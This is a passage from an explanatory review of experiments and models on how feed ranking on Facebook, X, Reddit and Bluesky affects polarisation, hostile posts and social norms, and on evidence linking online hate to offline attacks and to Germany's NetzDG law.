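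Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed are untrustworthy, compared with 12 in the ordinary ranked feed. If emergency measures cut the 12 to 9, ranking will seem to reduce users' exposure to such posts when it normally increases it. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the original study's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

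The objection applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy content. It also weakens the null result on attitudes, because the comparison group's ranked feed contained unusually little untrustworthy content for part of the experiment.

In July 2026, another study of the 2020 election by Meta and academics found that removing posts from untrustworthy sources did not measurably change users' beliefs. It also found that most users rarely saw such posts, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Removing posts that most people rarely see cannot change the average much. If only a few people saw many posts demeaning a minority, removing those posts would also change the average little, even if they strongly affected those few.

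The 2020 feed experiment also leaves out any effect that ranking has by changing what people write, as Milli and colleagues point out.

### Turning ranking on at X

In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one. The experiment measured the effect of turning ranking on in the first group and of turning it off in the second.

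| Outcome | Turning ranking on (percentage points) | Turning ranking off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Turning ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and news questions, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

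Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change in either direction. The Republican priorities included immigration and crime, but someone can consider immigration urgent without feeling contempt for immigrants. These results therefore don't show that ranking made anyone more hostile to a social group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning ranking on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. Suppose a woman with a chronological feed turns ranking on, discovers a conservative activist and follows him. If she later turns ranking off, she will still see his posts, because her chronological feed shows posts from everyone she follows. A person who has used a ranked feed for years may have followed many such accounts. This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in attitudes.

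The feeds fit this explanation. Among people who had turned ranking on, the share of conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had left it off. The share of conservative activists was 6 points higher. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

New follows may not fully explain the shift in attitudes. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, less than the shift on any of the three attitudes in the table. That measure misses people who already followed a conservative account and added more, but the ranked feed could also have changed people's minds without leading them to follow new accounts. The researchers also didn't turn ranking on and then off again for the same people, which would have been the best test of whether the effect lasts.

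People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently. Those who chose it were slightly older and more educated than the others and used X more often. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still have influenced them.

Switching everyone to a chronological feed would be a weak remedy for a norm that ranking has already damaged if users keep following the hostile accounts that ranking introduced them to.

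### Moving hostile political posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that targeted only one kind of post. The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder X's For You feed as people opened it.

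A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers classed a post as antidemocratic or hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

In summer 2024, 1,256 American users completed the ten-day study. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

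| Difference from the control group, on scales of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are small and uncertain, with plausible ranges of about 0.2 to 4.1 and −0.2 to −4.8. The effects on emotions were no longer detectable in the final survey. Still, the experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, because removing such posts and adding them had opposite effects.

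The extension warmed people's feelings by moving an average of 85 posts a day down the feed in one experiment, and cooled them by adding only 11 a day in the other. The added posts matched the reader's own political side, which may have made them more persuasive. Readers could also have learned from them what their own side accepts, but Piccardi and colleagues did not ask about that.

Showing participants fewer hostile posts didn't significantly reduce their engagement. They liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0% and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%, but both differences could be due to chance. Time on X didn't change significantly either. A platform would still care about a drop of more than a third in reposts if it were real, so the study doesn't show that platforms could make this change without losing engagement.

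### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five rules for changing the feeds, three selected through a competition judged by experts and two of their own. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group with normal feeds.

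| Rule | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose language a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative taking a liberal position | Not significant |
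| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

With all five rules combined, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The gap between participants' feelings for their own party and for the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

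This effect is tiny, though Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a rule for everyone, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and people posting had no reason to write differently for a few thousand scattered readers. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

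The effect on engagement depended on the platform. Participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval was an exception and reduced time on X. Engagement-based ranking may therefore not always maximise the time people spend on a platform.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences overall, such as fewer meaningful connections or more posts they thought were bad for the world. The decline was clearest for Add News (0.068 standard deviations) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Add News was also among the best rules for reducing polarisation.

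The researchers also measured something close to a perceived norm by asking participants how far an average supporter of the other party would consider political violence justified. The five rules together made the posts people saw somewhat better for a few months, but had no detectable effect on these answers or on participants' own support for violence.

Challenging Stereotypes also considered a norm. It argued that people wrongly expect their own side to punish them for engaging with opponents, and described this as pluralistic ignorance. But even a significant fall in polarisation wouldn't have shown that this expectation had changed.

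The sample was unusual because the researchers contacted over 250,000 people and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, so dropout is less likely to explain the differences between them.

### How a bridging rule counts votes

The two rules with "bridging" in their names judged a post by its language. More often, a bridging algorithm judges a post by who approves of it, in four steps:

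1. Divide users into groups that usually disagree.
2. Work out what share of each group approves of a post.
3. Give the post the lower of those shares as its score.
4. Rank posts by that score.

Here is an invented example with 100 voters from each of two political parties:

| Post | Approvals from party A | Approvals from party B | Total | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about Roma people | 40 | 38 | 78 | 38% |
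| Insult to party B's voters | 70 | 5 | 75 | 5% |
| Plan to reopen a library | 35 | 30 | 65 | 30% |
| Roma woman's account of being refused a flat | 50 | 10 | 60 | 10% |

A ranking by total approvals would put the insult second. The bridging rule puts it last because hardly anyone in party B approves of it, and the library plan rises to second place. More approvals from party A wouldn't raise the insult's rank, since the rule counts only the lower of the two parties' approval shares.

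But the joke about Roma people still ranks first. Bridging between two parties doesn't protect a group that both look down on. The Roma woman's account scores poorly because one party dislikes it, although it may be the post that the other readers most need to see.

The choice of groups can change this result. If the rule compared Roma with non-Roma users, and only 2% of Roma users approved of the joke, the joke's score would be at most 2%. The rule uses the percentage of each group that approves rather than the number of people, so a small minority would have as much influence as everyone else combined. But a platform would have to know or infer who belongs to the minority, which many members might not want.

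Diverse Approval used predicted votes instead of real ones. A language model predicted, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from each side, and the rule favoured posts with higher scores from whichever side rated them lower. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against what Republicans and Democrats thought.

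### Bridging with real votes

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and two colleagues that used real votes. The researchers first asked 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to upvote, downvote or ignore 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

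The researchers compared five ways of choosing the three posts:

- at random
- by total engagement of any kind
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides
- by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

Readers whose feeds favoured posts approved by their own side ended up with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. They also rated these posts as more insightful, which makes it harder to improve feeds by asking users what they find informative.

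The university reports that bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives "in some cases" and that the accuracy rule improved factual judgements. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* is more cautious, describing "partial support" for both alternatives and effects that varied greatly by topic. Neither institution gives the size of the effects. The experiment also couldn't measure whether people would use a bridging feed less, because participants read three assigned posts instead of browsing a feed they could stop using.

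### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could ask users what they want to see instead of predicting their reactions. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets that each participant in their Twitter audit had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. Each participant's new feed consisted of their ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

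This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, along with hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

This could make things worse for marginalised groups. Someone who enjoys jokes about migrants can ask to see more of them and ask not to see posts by people who object. The feed would then follow that person's stated wishes and remove the evidence that others disapprove.

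Milli and colleagues also tried a small correction, which chooses the least hostile tweets, instead of random ones, from those the reader is indifferent to. If a reader wants 7 of the 20 tweets, is indifferent to 8 and rejects 5, all 7 get in and the 3 least hostile of the 8 fill the remaining places. This greatly reduces hostility towards opponents without showing more tweets from the reader's own side than Twitter's ranking did. But it can't remove a hostile tweet that the reader wants.

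Nobody used the feed, so the simulation can't show how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting it. The simulation also had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from opponents that readers would welcome.

A platform can also change people's choices by adding a signal without changing the order. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose between comments. When they saw only popularity scores, 50.9% of their choices went to the comment that an AI system had rated as more constructive. When they also saw the AI's rating, this rose to 68.5%. Such a rating could compete with like counts as a sign of what is acceptable, although it would show what the platform approves of rather than what other people do.

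### Would hostility spread without ranking?

One objection to all these efforts is that the problem lies in how people share posts and choose whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make this case in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with a simulated platform. A language model controlled 500 users, with backgrounds based on an American election survey, who could post, repost and follow one another.

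The simulated users in Larooij and Törnberg's study mostly followed others from their own party. A few users had most of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. The researchers conclude that such problems may come from the basic structure of social media, because people repost what provokes them and those reposts show others new accounts to follow.

The standard feed still used some ranking. Half of each user's ten posts came from strangers, and these were weighted towards posts with many reposts. A version that showed the strangers' posts newest first is a better test. In that version, the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203, so attention was spread much more evenly. But the link between partisanship and influence became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more among ordinary ones.

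A bridging rule based on the language of posts weakened that link more than any of the other five changes tested. It also concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts. Hiding follower and repost counts made little difference.

The simulation gives reason to think that removing ranking may not remove the advantage of extreme users, but it is weak evidence that ranking does no harm. The original correlation between partisanship and followers was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Partisanship is also a poor stand-in for incivility, since committed partisans can be polite. On Facebook itself, the chronological feed reduced exposure to uncivil posts and slurs.

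Simulated users may also react differently from people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) say in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* that experiments with simulated users can supplement human experiments but not replace them. In their simulation of X, news received 7.6% of all reactions when they added two news posts to a 40-post feed, and 40.8% when they put the two posts in first and third place.

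The model received all 40 posts at once as text, while a person scrolls through them and may stop at any point, so the 40.8% may partly reflect how a language model reads a list rather than how strongly ranking affects people. Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news with an experiment on real people and found that it went in the same direction, but they did not make that comparison for the effect of position.

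Ranking could make hostility worse even if hostility can also arise without it. Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts real users saw, and the users' feelings changed within a week. A simulation can't disprove that result, though it suggests that reordering the feed would solve only part of the problem.

### When software mistakes the target for the abuser

Another objection is that rules against toxic posts can silence the people they are meant to protect, for example when a classifier labels a gay man's joking use of a slur as abuse.

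The rule that Stray and colleagues used to move toxic posts down shows what such an error could do. In simplified form, it is

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" and "toxicity" stand for groups of attributes that count against a post. Suppose the gay man's post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity. Its total is 0.45. If the classifier misreads the slur and rates its toxicity at 0.9, the total falls to 0.05, and a bland post with a bridging score of 0.2 and no toxicity overtakes it.

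High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. Suppose members of a minority write 1,000 posts, of which 10 are abusive, and a classifier catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless posts, or about 50. It is right about 95% of the time, yet roughly 85% of the posts it demotes are harmless. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of other people's harmless posts, a harmless post by a member of the minority would be five times as likely to be demoted.

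The 2024 experiments show that classifiers still make such errors, but they don't show how often the errors affect marginalised people in particular. Stray and colleagues dropped the attributes for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation because these attributes flagged too many constructive posts. They also dropped "nuance", which mostly measured comment length.

Newer language models can take more context into account. Piccardi and colleagues say that their model agreed with trained annotators about hostile political attitudes about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But a model can match the average annotator and still misread a dialect or an in-joke that few annotators know. To find out whether this one does, researchers would need to compare its errors on posts by different groups, preferably with members of those groups labelling the posts.

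Even a perfect classifier could demote the wrong posts, because the rule moved down posts that express moral outrage, which would include an angry post about a racist attack. If other users stop seeing such posts, they may conclude that few people object to racism.

A platform could reduce the risk by choosing narrower categories and checking how often the classifier is wrong about each group. It could also avoid demoting posts altogether. Add News reduced polarisation about as much as the rule that demoted toxic posts, and it left every existing post in the feed. But those posts included the insults, and its users were among those who reported worse experiences.

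## Whether norms travel faster online, and whether they carry over offline

The claim that norms travel faster online could mean that posts spread faster, that people are quicker to revise their idea of what others do and accept, or that they are quicker to change their own behaviour. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, people may see a demeaning joke within hours of its posting, but take months to decide that such jokes are normal and years to repeat one at work.

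In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed changed what participants thought about others but had no detectable effect on their own behaviour. Counting how many people each post reached could not have revealed either result.

### How fast posts spread

The best-known figures on speed come from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which analysed about 126,000 "cascades" (a tweet and all its retweets) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were also 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even when the analysis accounted for how active and popular its author was. The sample contains only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate.

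Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, so comparing all false stories with all true ones partly means comparing large cascades with small ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compares cascades of the same size and finds that the structural differences almost disappear. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that false stories are more likely to reach 100 people, but the ones that do spread in much the same way as true stories that reach 100 people. The main difference is how "infectious" they are, meaning how readily people pass them on.

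A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in size. Suppose each person who shares a story leads R others to share it on average, where R is less than 1. Then

average number of sharers = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

R is the average number of new sharers that each sharer of a story leads to. If R is 0.8, a story gets 5 sharers on average, including the first, and if R is 0.9, it gets 10. Ranking could raise R just by showing each share to more people, even if those people are no more likely to pass the story on.

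But the Twitter data provide little evidence about the effect of ranking. Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking only in 2016, so false news had spread faster than true news for years without it. The study also compared true and false news only on Twitter, with no comparison to offline rumours.

Researchers often can't tell how a post reached someone. Suppose Ana posts a joke, Ben retweets it, and Carla sees Ben's retweet and retweets it too. Twitter's data would link both retweets directly to Ana. Vosoughi and colleagues inferred the missing links from the timing of retweets and who followed whom. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt over 40,000 of the same cascades under other plausible assumptions, such as giving more weight to people with many followers. For cascades of more than about 100 people, any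 two versions shared less than a fifth of their links on average.

This undermines claims about who passed a norm to whom, but not the finding about 1,500 people, because people and minutes can be counted without knowing the route. Ranked feeds make the problem worse because Carla may follow neither Ana nor Ben. According to DeVerna and colleagues, at least 50% of posts in X's For You feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

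### Why one exposure may not be enough

News can spread by simple contagion, in which one contact is enough. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed can tell others straight away. Norms may spread by complex contagion, in which people need to see several others do something before they join in. Mocking a minority in public is risky if others might disapprove, so a cautious person may wait until a few friends have done it.

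Amplification could matter more for complex contagion. Suppose a woman has five contacts, and there is a 10% chance that she sees a demeaning joke from each of them this week. If ranking doubles that chance, the results are:

| Chance of seeing a joke from each contact | Sees at least one contact joking | Sees at least three contacts joking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% |

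Her chance of seeing at least one contact who makes the joke rises by about two-thirds, but her chance of seeing three rises almost sevenfold. The numbers are invented and calculated as if each contact acted independently. The effect would be weaker if the extra jokes came from strangers whose opinions she doesn't care about.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. Macy and Evtushenko credit the paper with shifting attention from people's average interest in joining in to how that interest varies from person to person.

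For example, ten people in a group chat might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 tells a demeaning joke unprompted. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are telling such jokes. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the process would stop after one joke.

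Suppose the members' feeds then show them a similar joke by an outsider. If they count it as a second example, the two people with a threshold of 2 join in and everyone else follows. The same post would change nothing in a group where the lowest threshold after the first joker's is 5. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on one group and none on another that looks almost identical.

Thresholds also make speed hard to define. A norm may hold for years and then collapse in an afternoon, so the measured speed of change depends on when measurement begins. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, point out that historical cases of sudden change don't show which models can predict it, which is one reason researchers have turned to laboratory experiments.

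### A minority of about a quarter

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers randomly paired people within each group and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon settled on a single name.

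The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name. Confederates made up less than 25% of members in five groups and 25% or more in five others.

| Confederates' share of the group | Other members using the new name at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
| 31% | 100% |

The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate changed the outcome from failure to success.

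The researchers' model helps explain why the change is so abrupt. In the model, people choose whichever name would have worked best with their recent partners, and it fits the experiment well if they remember about 12. When only the confederates have switched and they make up 15% of the people someone meets, the chance that most of that person's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.07%. At 25%, it is about 1.4%, some 20 times higher. Each person who switches, even briefly, then makes such a majority more likely for everyone else.

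Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Participants had no moral stake in what to call a face and were paid to agree, so the experiment removed most of what makes real norms hard to change. A norm against mocking a minority has committed defenders, including members of that minority.

A skewed feed could make a smaller group look like a quarter of the population. If a feed boosted demeaning posts by 39%, the increase Morosini and colleagues measured for toxic posts on X, those posts would have to make up 18% of the platform to fill a quarter of the feed. However, participants in the experiment lost money whenever they disagreed with a confederate, while someone who sees a demeaning post can scroll past it.

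### How much time could ranking save?

A simple model of spread is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = βx(1 − x)

Here x is the share of people who have adopted a behaviour, t is time in weeks, and β (beta) sets how quickly contact between adopters and others produces new adopters. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because there are few people left to convert. The time it takes to get from a share x₀ to a share x₁ is

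t = (1 ÷ β) × ln[(x₁ ÷ (1 − x₁)) ÷ (x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀))]

A rise from 1% to 25% is a 33-fold increase in the odds, from 1:99 to 1:3. The natural logarithm of 33 is about 3.5, so the rise takes 3.5 ÷ 0.1 = 35 weeks if β is 0.1 per week. If ranking raises β by half, to 0.15, it takes about 23 weeks.

| Share reached, starting from 1% | Weeks if β = 0.1 | Weeks if β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 11 |
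| 25% | 35 | 23 |
| 50% | 46 | 31 |
| 90% | 68 | 45 |

Raising β by half always cuts the time by a third, but the apparent size of the effect depends on when someone measures it. After 23 weeks, a quarter of people have adopted the behaviour with ranking and about 9% without it, a nearly threefold difference. Ranking has only brought the same change forward by 12 weeks, though, and everyone eventually adopts the behaviour with or without it.

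The values of β are invented, and a 50% increase in exposure wouldn't necessarily raise β by 50%. The model also makes several strong assumptions:

- Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.
- Every contact has the same effect, so nobody needs to see several people do something first.
- β stays the same throughout.
- Nobody resists, and nobody who adopts the behaviour gives it up.

The groups in the naming experiment also mixed evenly, according to Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials. But minorities of up to 21% had almost no effect, whereas in the logistic model even 1% eventually converts everyone.

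Allowing people to give up the behaviour changes the result completely. If 12% of adopters drop it each week, the equation becomes

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − 0.12x

In this version, ranking determines whether the behaviour survives. With β at 0.1, people abandon the behaviour faster than others take it up, so it dies out. With β at 0.15, it spreads to 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 20% of people and stays there.

### Slow and fast change offline

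It is hard to say whether norms change faster online than offline, partly because offline norms change at such different speeds. Hostility can last for centuries. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) cites research by Voigtländer and Voth, who found that places in Germany that had pogroms during the Black Death were more likely to have pogroms in the 1920s and attacks on synagogues as the Nazis rose to power.

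Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) found in *From Extreme to Mainstream* that a public signal can also change people's behaviour within minutes. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, but Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. They told about half the participants that Trump had won and the rest that Clinton had, and both statements were true.

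The researchers then offered participants a cash bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation, and quoted its founder, who wrote that European-American society needs a European-American majority to survive. They promised some participants anonymity and gave others reason to think that people from their area would see their decision.

| Share who authorised the donation | Anonymous | Apparently public |
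|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Participants who heard that Clinton had won were less willing to donate in public than in private. This reluctance vanished among those who heard that Trump had won. Private donations hardly differed between the two groups, so the news probably didn't make anyone more xenophobic. It seems to have made people who already held such views more comfortable showing them.

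Participants who heard about Trump's victory also gave higher estimates of how many Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement, averaging 50% compared with 43% among those who heard about Clinton's. They gave these estimates after the donation, so some donors may have raised theirs to justify donating. The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

In a second experiment, on whether others punish such behaviour, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to split $2 with someone who had made the donation. Participants gave more to a public donor if they heard that Trump, rather than Clinton, had won the donor's area. The researchers suggest that participants who heard Trump had won were less sure the donor was a true xenophobe, since the donor might have been trying to fit in. A norm can therefore weaken because people who still object to a behaviour become more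 forgiving of it.

An election may be an unusually strong signal because it counts everyone's votes and everyone hears the result. Someone who sees a hostile post in a personalised feed doesn't know whether her neighbours have seen it. A trending list or a post with 200,000 likes is closer to an election result because she can tell that many other people have seen it.

How much a statement changes norms depends on who says it as well as who hears it. *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, by Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt, found that anti-immigrant statements by mainstream politicians eroded norms of tolerance more than those by radical-right politicians, which provoked a backlash among left-wing people. A feed that promotes fringe activists could therefore change norms less than its volume of hostile posts suggests.

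None of these studies measured how quickly the same norm changed both on a platform and offline, so they can't show that norms change faster online. Norms on social media are often more extreme than offline ones, according to a psychology paper quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Social media makes you weird* (2024). But a norm can be more extreme without having changed quickly.

### From Facebook posts to attacks on refugees

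Some of the strongest evidence that online hostility affects life offline comes from Germany. Müller and Schwarz examined 3,335 incidents against refugees in 4,466 municipalities between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds involved damage to refugees' homes, and most of the rest were assaults, arson or incidents at demonstrations.

The researchers counted how many posts about refugees appeared each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They also estimated what share of each municipality's residents used the page. In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities where a larger share of residents used the page.

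AfD supporters might also react more strongly to the same television news, so this pattern alone doesn't show that Facebook caused any attacks. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at Facebook and internet outages. Suppose that in a typical week of angry posts, attacks rise from 2 to 6 in a set of towns with heavy Facebook use and from 2 to 3 in a set with light use. If television caused that difference, it should remain when Facebook is down. If both sets of towns have 3 attacks during an outage, Facebook is the more likely cause. In the real data, the link between angry weeks, Facebook use and attacks disappeared during outages.

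The result also held when the researchers measured general Facebook use by counting followers of the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular in all regions and classes. AfD posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees.

The evidence from local internet outages is weaker than it sounds. The study's summary statistics imply only about 300 such outages among almost 500,000 combinations of municipality and week. If the outages had no effect, about two attacks would have happened during them at the average rate. Facebook's nationwide outages affected far more people, but occurred in only about nine of the 111 weeks.

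Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads hostility that has other causes. They measure the effect of access to Facebook as a whole, including its groups and private messages, so a Facebook with a chronological feed might have had the same effect.

### Early users in Russia and the United States

Studies of other countries compare places where a platform happened to catch on early with places where it did not. In 2019 Bursztyn and other colleagues did this for VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook. VK spread sooner in the home cities of people who had been at university with its founder, which gave some cities more users for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Wider use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong.

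In their American study, Müller and Schwarz used a 2007 festival in Texas that helped make Twitter popular. Counties with more residents who joined Twitter around the time of the festival later had more users. After Trump's presidential campaign began, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in counties with higher Twitter use.

These comparisons are informative if the early users' home towns were not already heading for more hate crime. Like the German study, they measure the effect of using a platform, not of its ranking.

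### What changed when Germany fined platforms for leaving hate up

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied the law's effects.

They first compared tweets about refugees from users who had been more toxic before the law with those from users who had been less toxic. Toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by about 5% among AfD followers. Part of the 19% drop may have happened without the law, because people chosen for an unusually toxic period tend to be less toxic afterwards. The researchers didn't choose AfD followers for their toxicity, so the 5% figure is more reliable. Both figures combine the effect of removing tweets with any effect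 on what people wrote, because the data contained only tweets that were still online.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues tracked attacks in each municipality over time and checked whether they fell more after the law where more people followed the AfD on Facebook. Attacks fell by 1% for each standard deviation of additional AfD followers per resident. Before the law, trends were similar in places with many and few AfD followers, which makes it less likely that these places were already diverging.

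Another estimate compares Germany with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier hate-crime rates matched Germany's. It suggests the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year, including crimes against groups other than refugees.

Attacks could have fallen without a change in norms. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder for attackers to organise. Surveys of the same people over time found no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees. But these surveys measured people's own attitudes, so they could have missed a change in what people thought their neighbours would accept.

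*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) describes the law's online and offline effects as "instant". That would be fast for a change in behaviour, but the finding concerns a small number of violent people and a law about removing posts. Ranking a hateful post lower might do less to prevent an attack than removing it, because people planning an attack can still go straight to the page or group where the post appeared.

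## Measuring the effect of ranking on norms

The research on Germany's hate-speech law didn't record anyone's feed or measure perceived norms. Measuring every step from ranking to life offline is hard, largely because a norm belongs to a group, may change slowly and exists partly in people's beliefs about each other.

### Choosing a baseline

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one understates the effect of ranking, because the chronological feed includes posts from any hostile accounts that the user follows because of ranking. The feeds can also influence each other, since a platform may use her likes in one to choose posts for the other. Morosini and colleagues expect this to make the feeds more alike, which would mean that their audit of X underestimated amplification.

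The best remedy is to use several baselines that each remove a different part of the system. Here is an invented example:

| Feed | Demeaning posts per 100 |
|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 4 |
| Random selection from all the posts the software considered | 5 |
| Ranked feed | 6 |

One of the two extra posts results from drawing on a wider pool that includes strangers' posts, and the other results from ranking that pool. Outsiders usually can't build the middle feed, which uses the wider pool without ranking it, because only the platform knows which posts its software chose from.

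The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers could also compare this feed with the usual one. Because it could still rank posts by their overall popularity, the comparison may isolate the effect of personalisation. The European Data Protection Board, which advises on EU privacy law, tells platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) to present the options equally and to stop profiling users while the non-profiled option is on. People who choose that option probably differ from those who don't, so researchers would still need to assign it at random.

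A platform can change its feed ranking during a study, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out about the 2020 Facebook experiment, so researchers need a dated record of every change.

### When one person's feed affects everyone else

Most experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals and compare those people with others. This works if one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else (statisticians call such effects interference), but a norm depends on what other people do.

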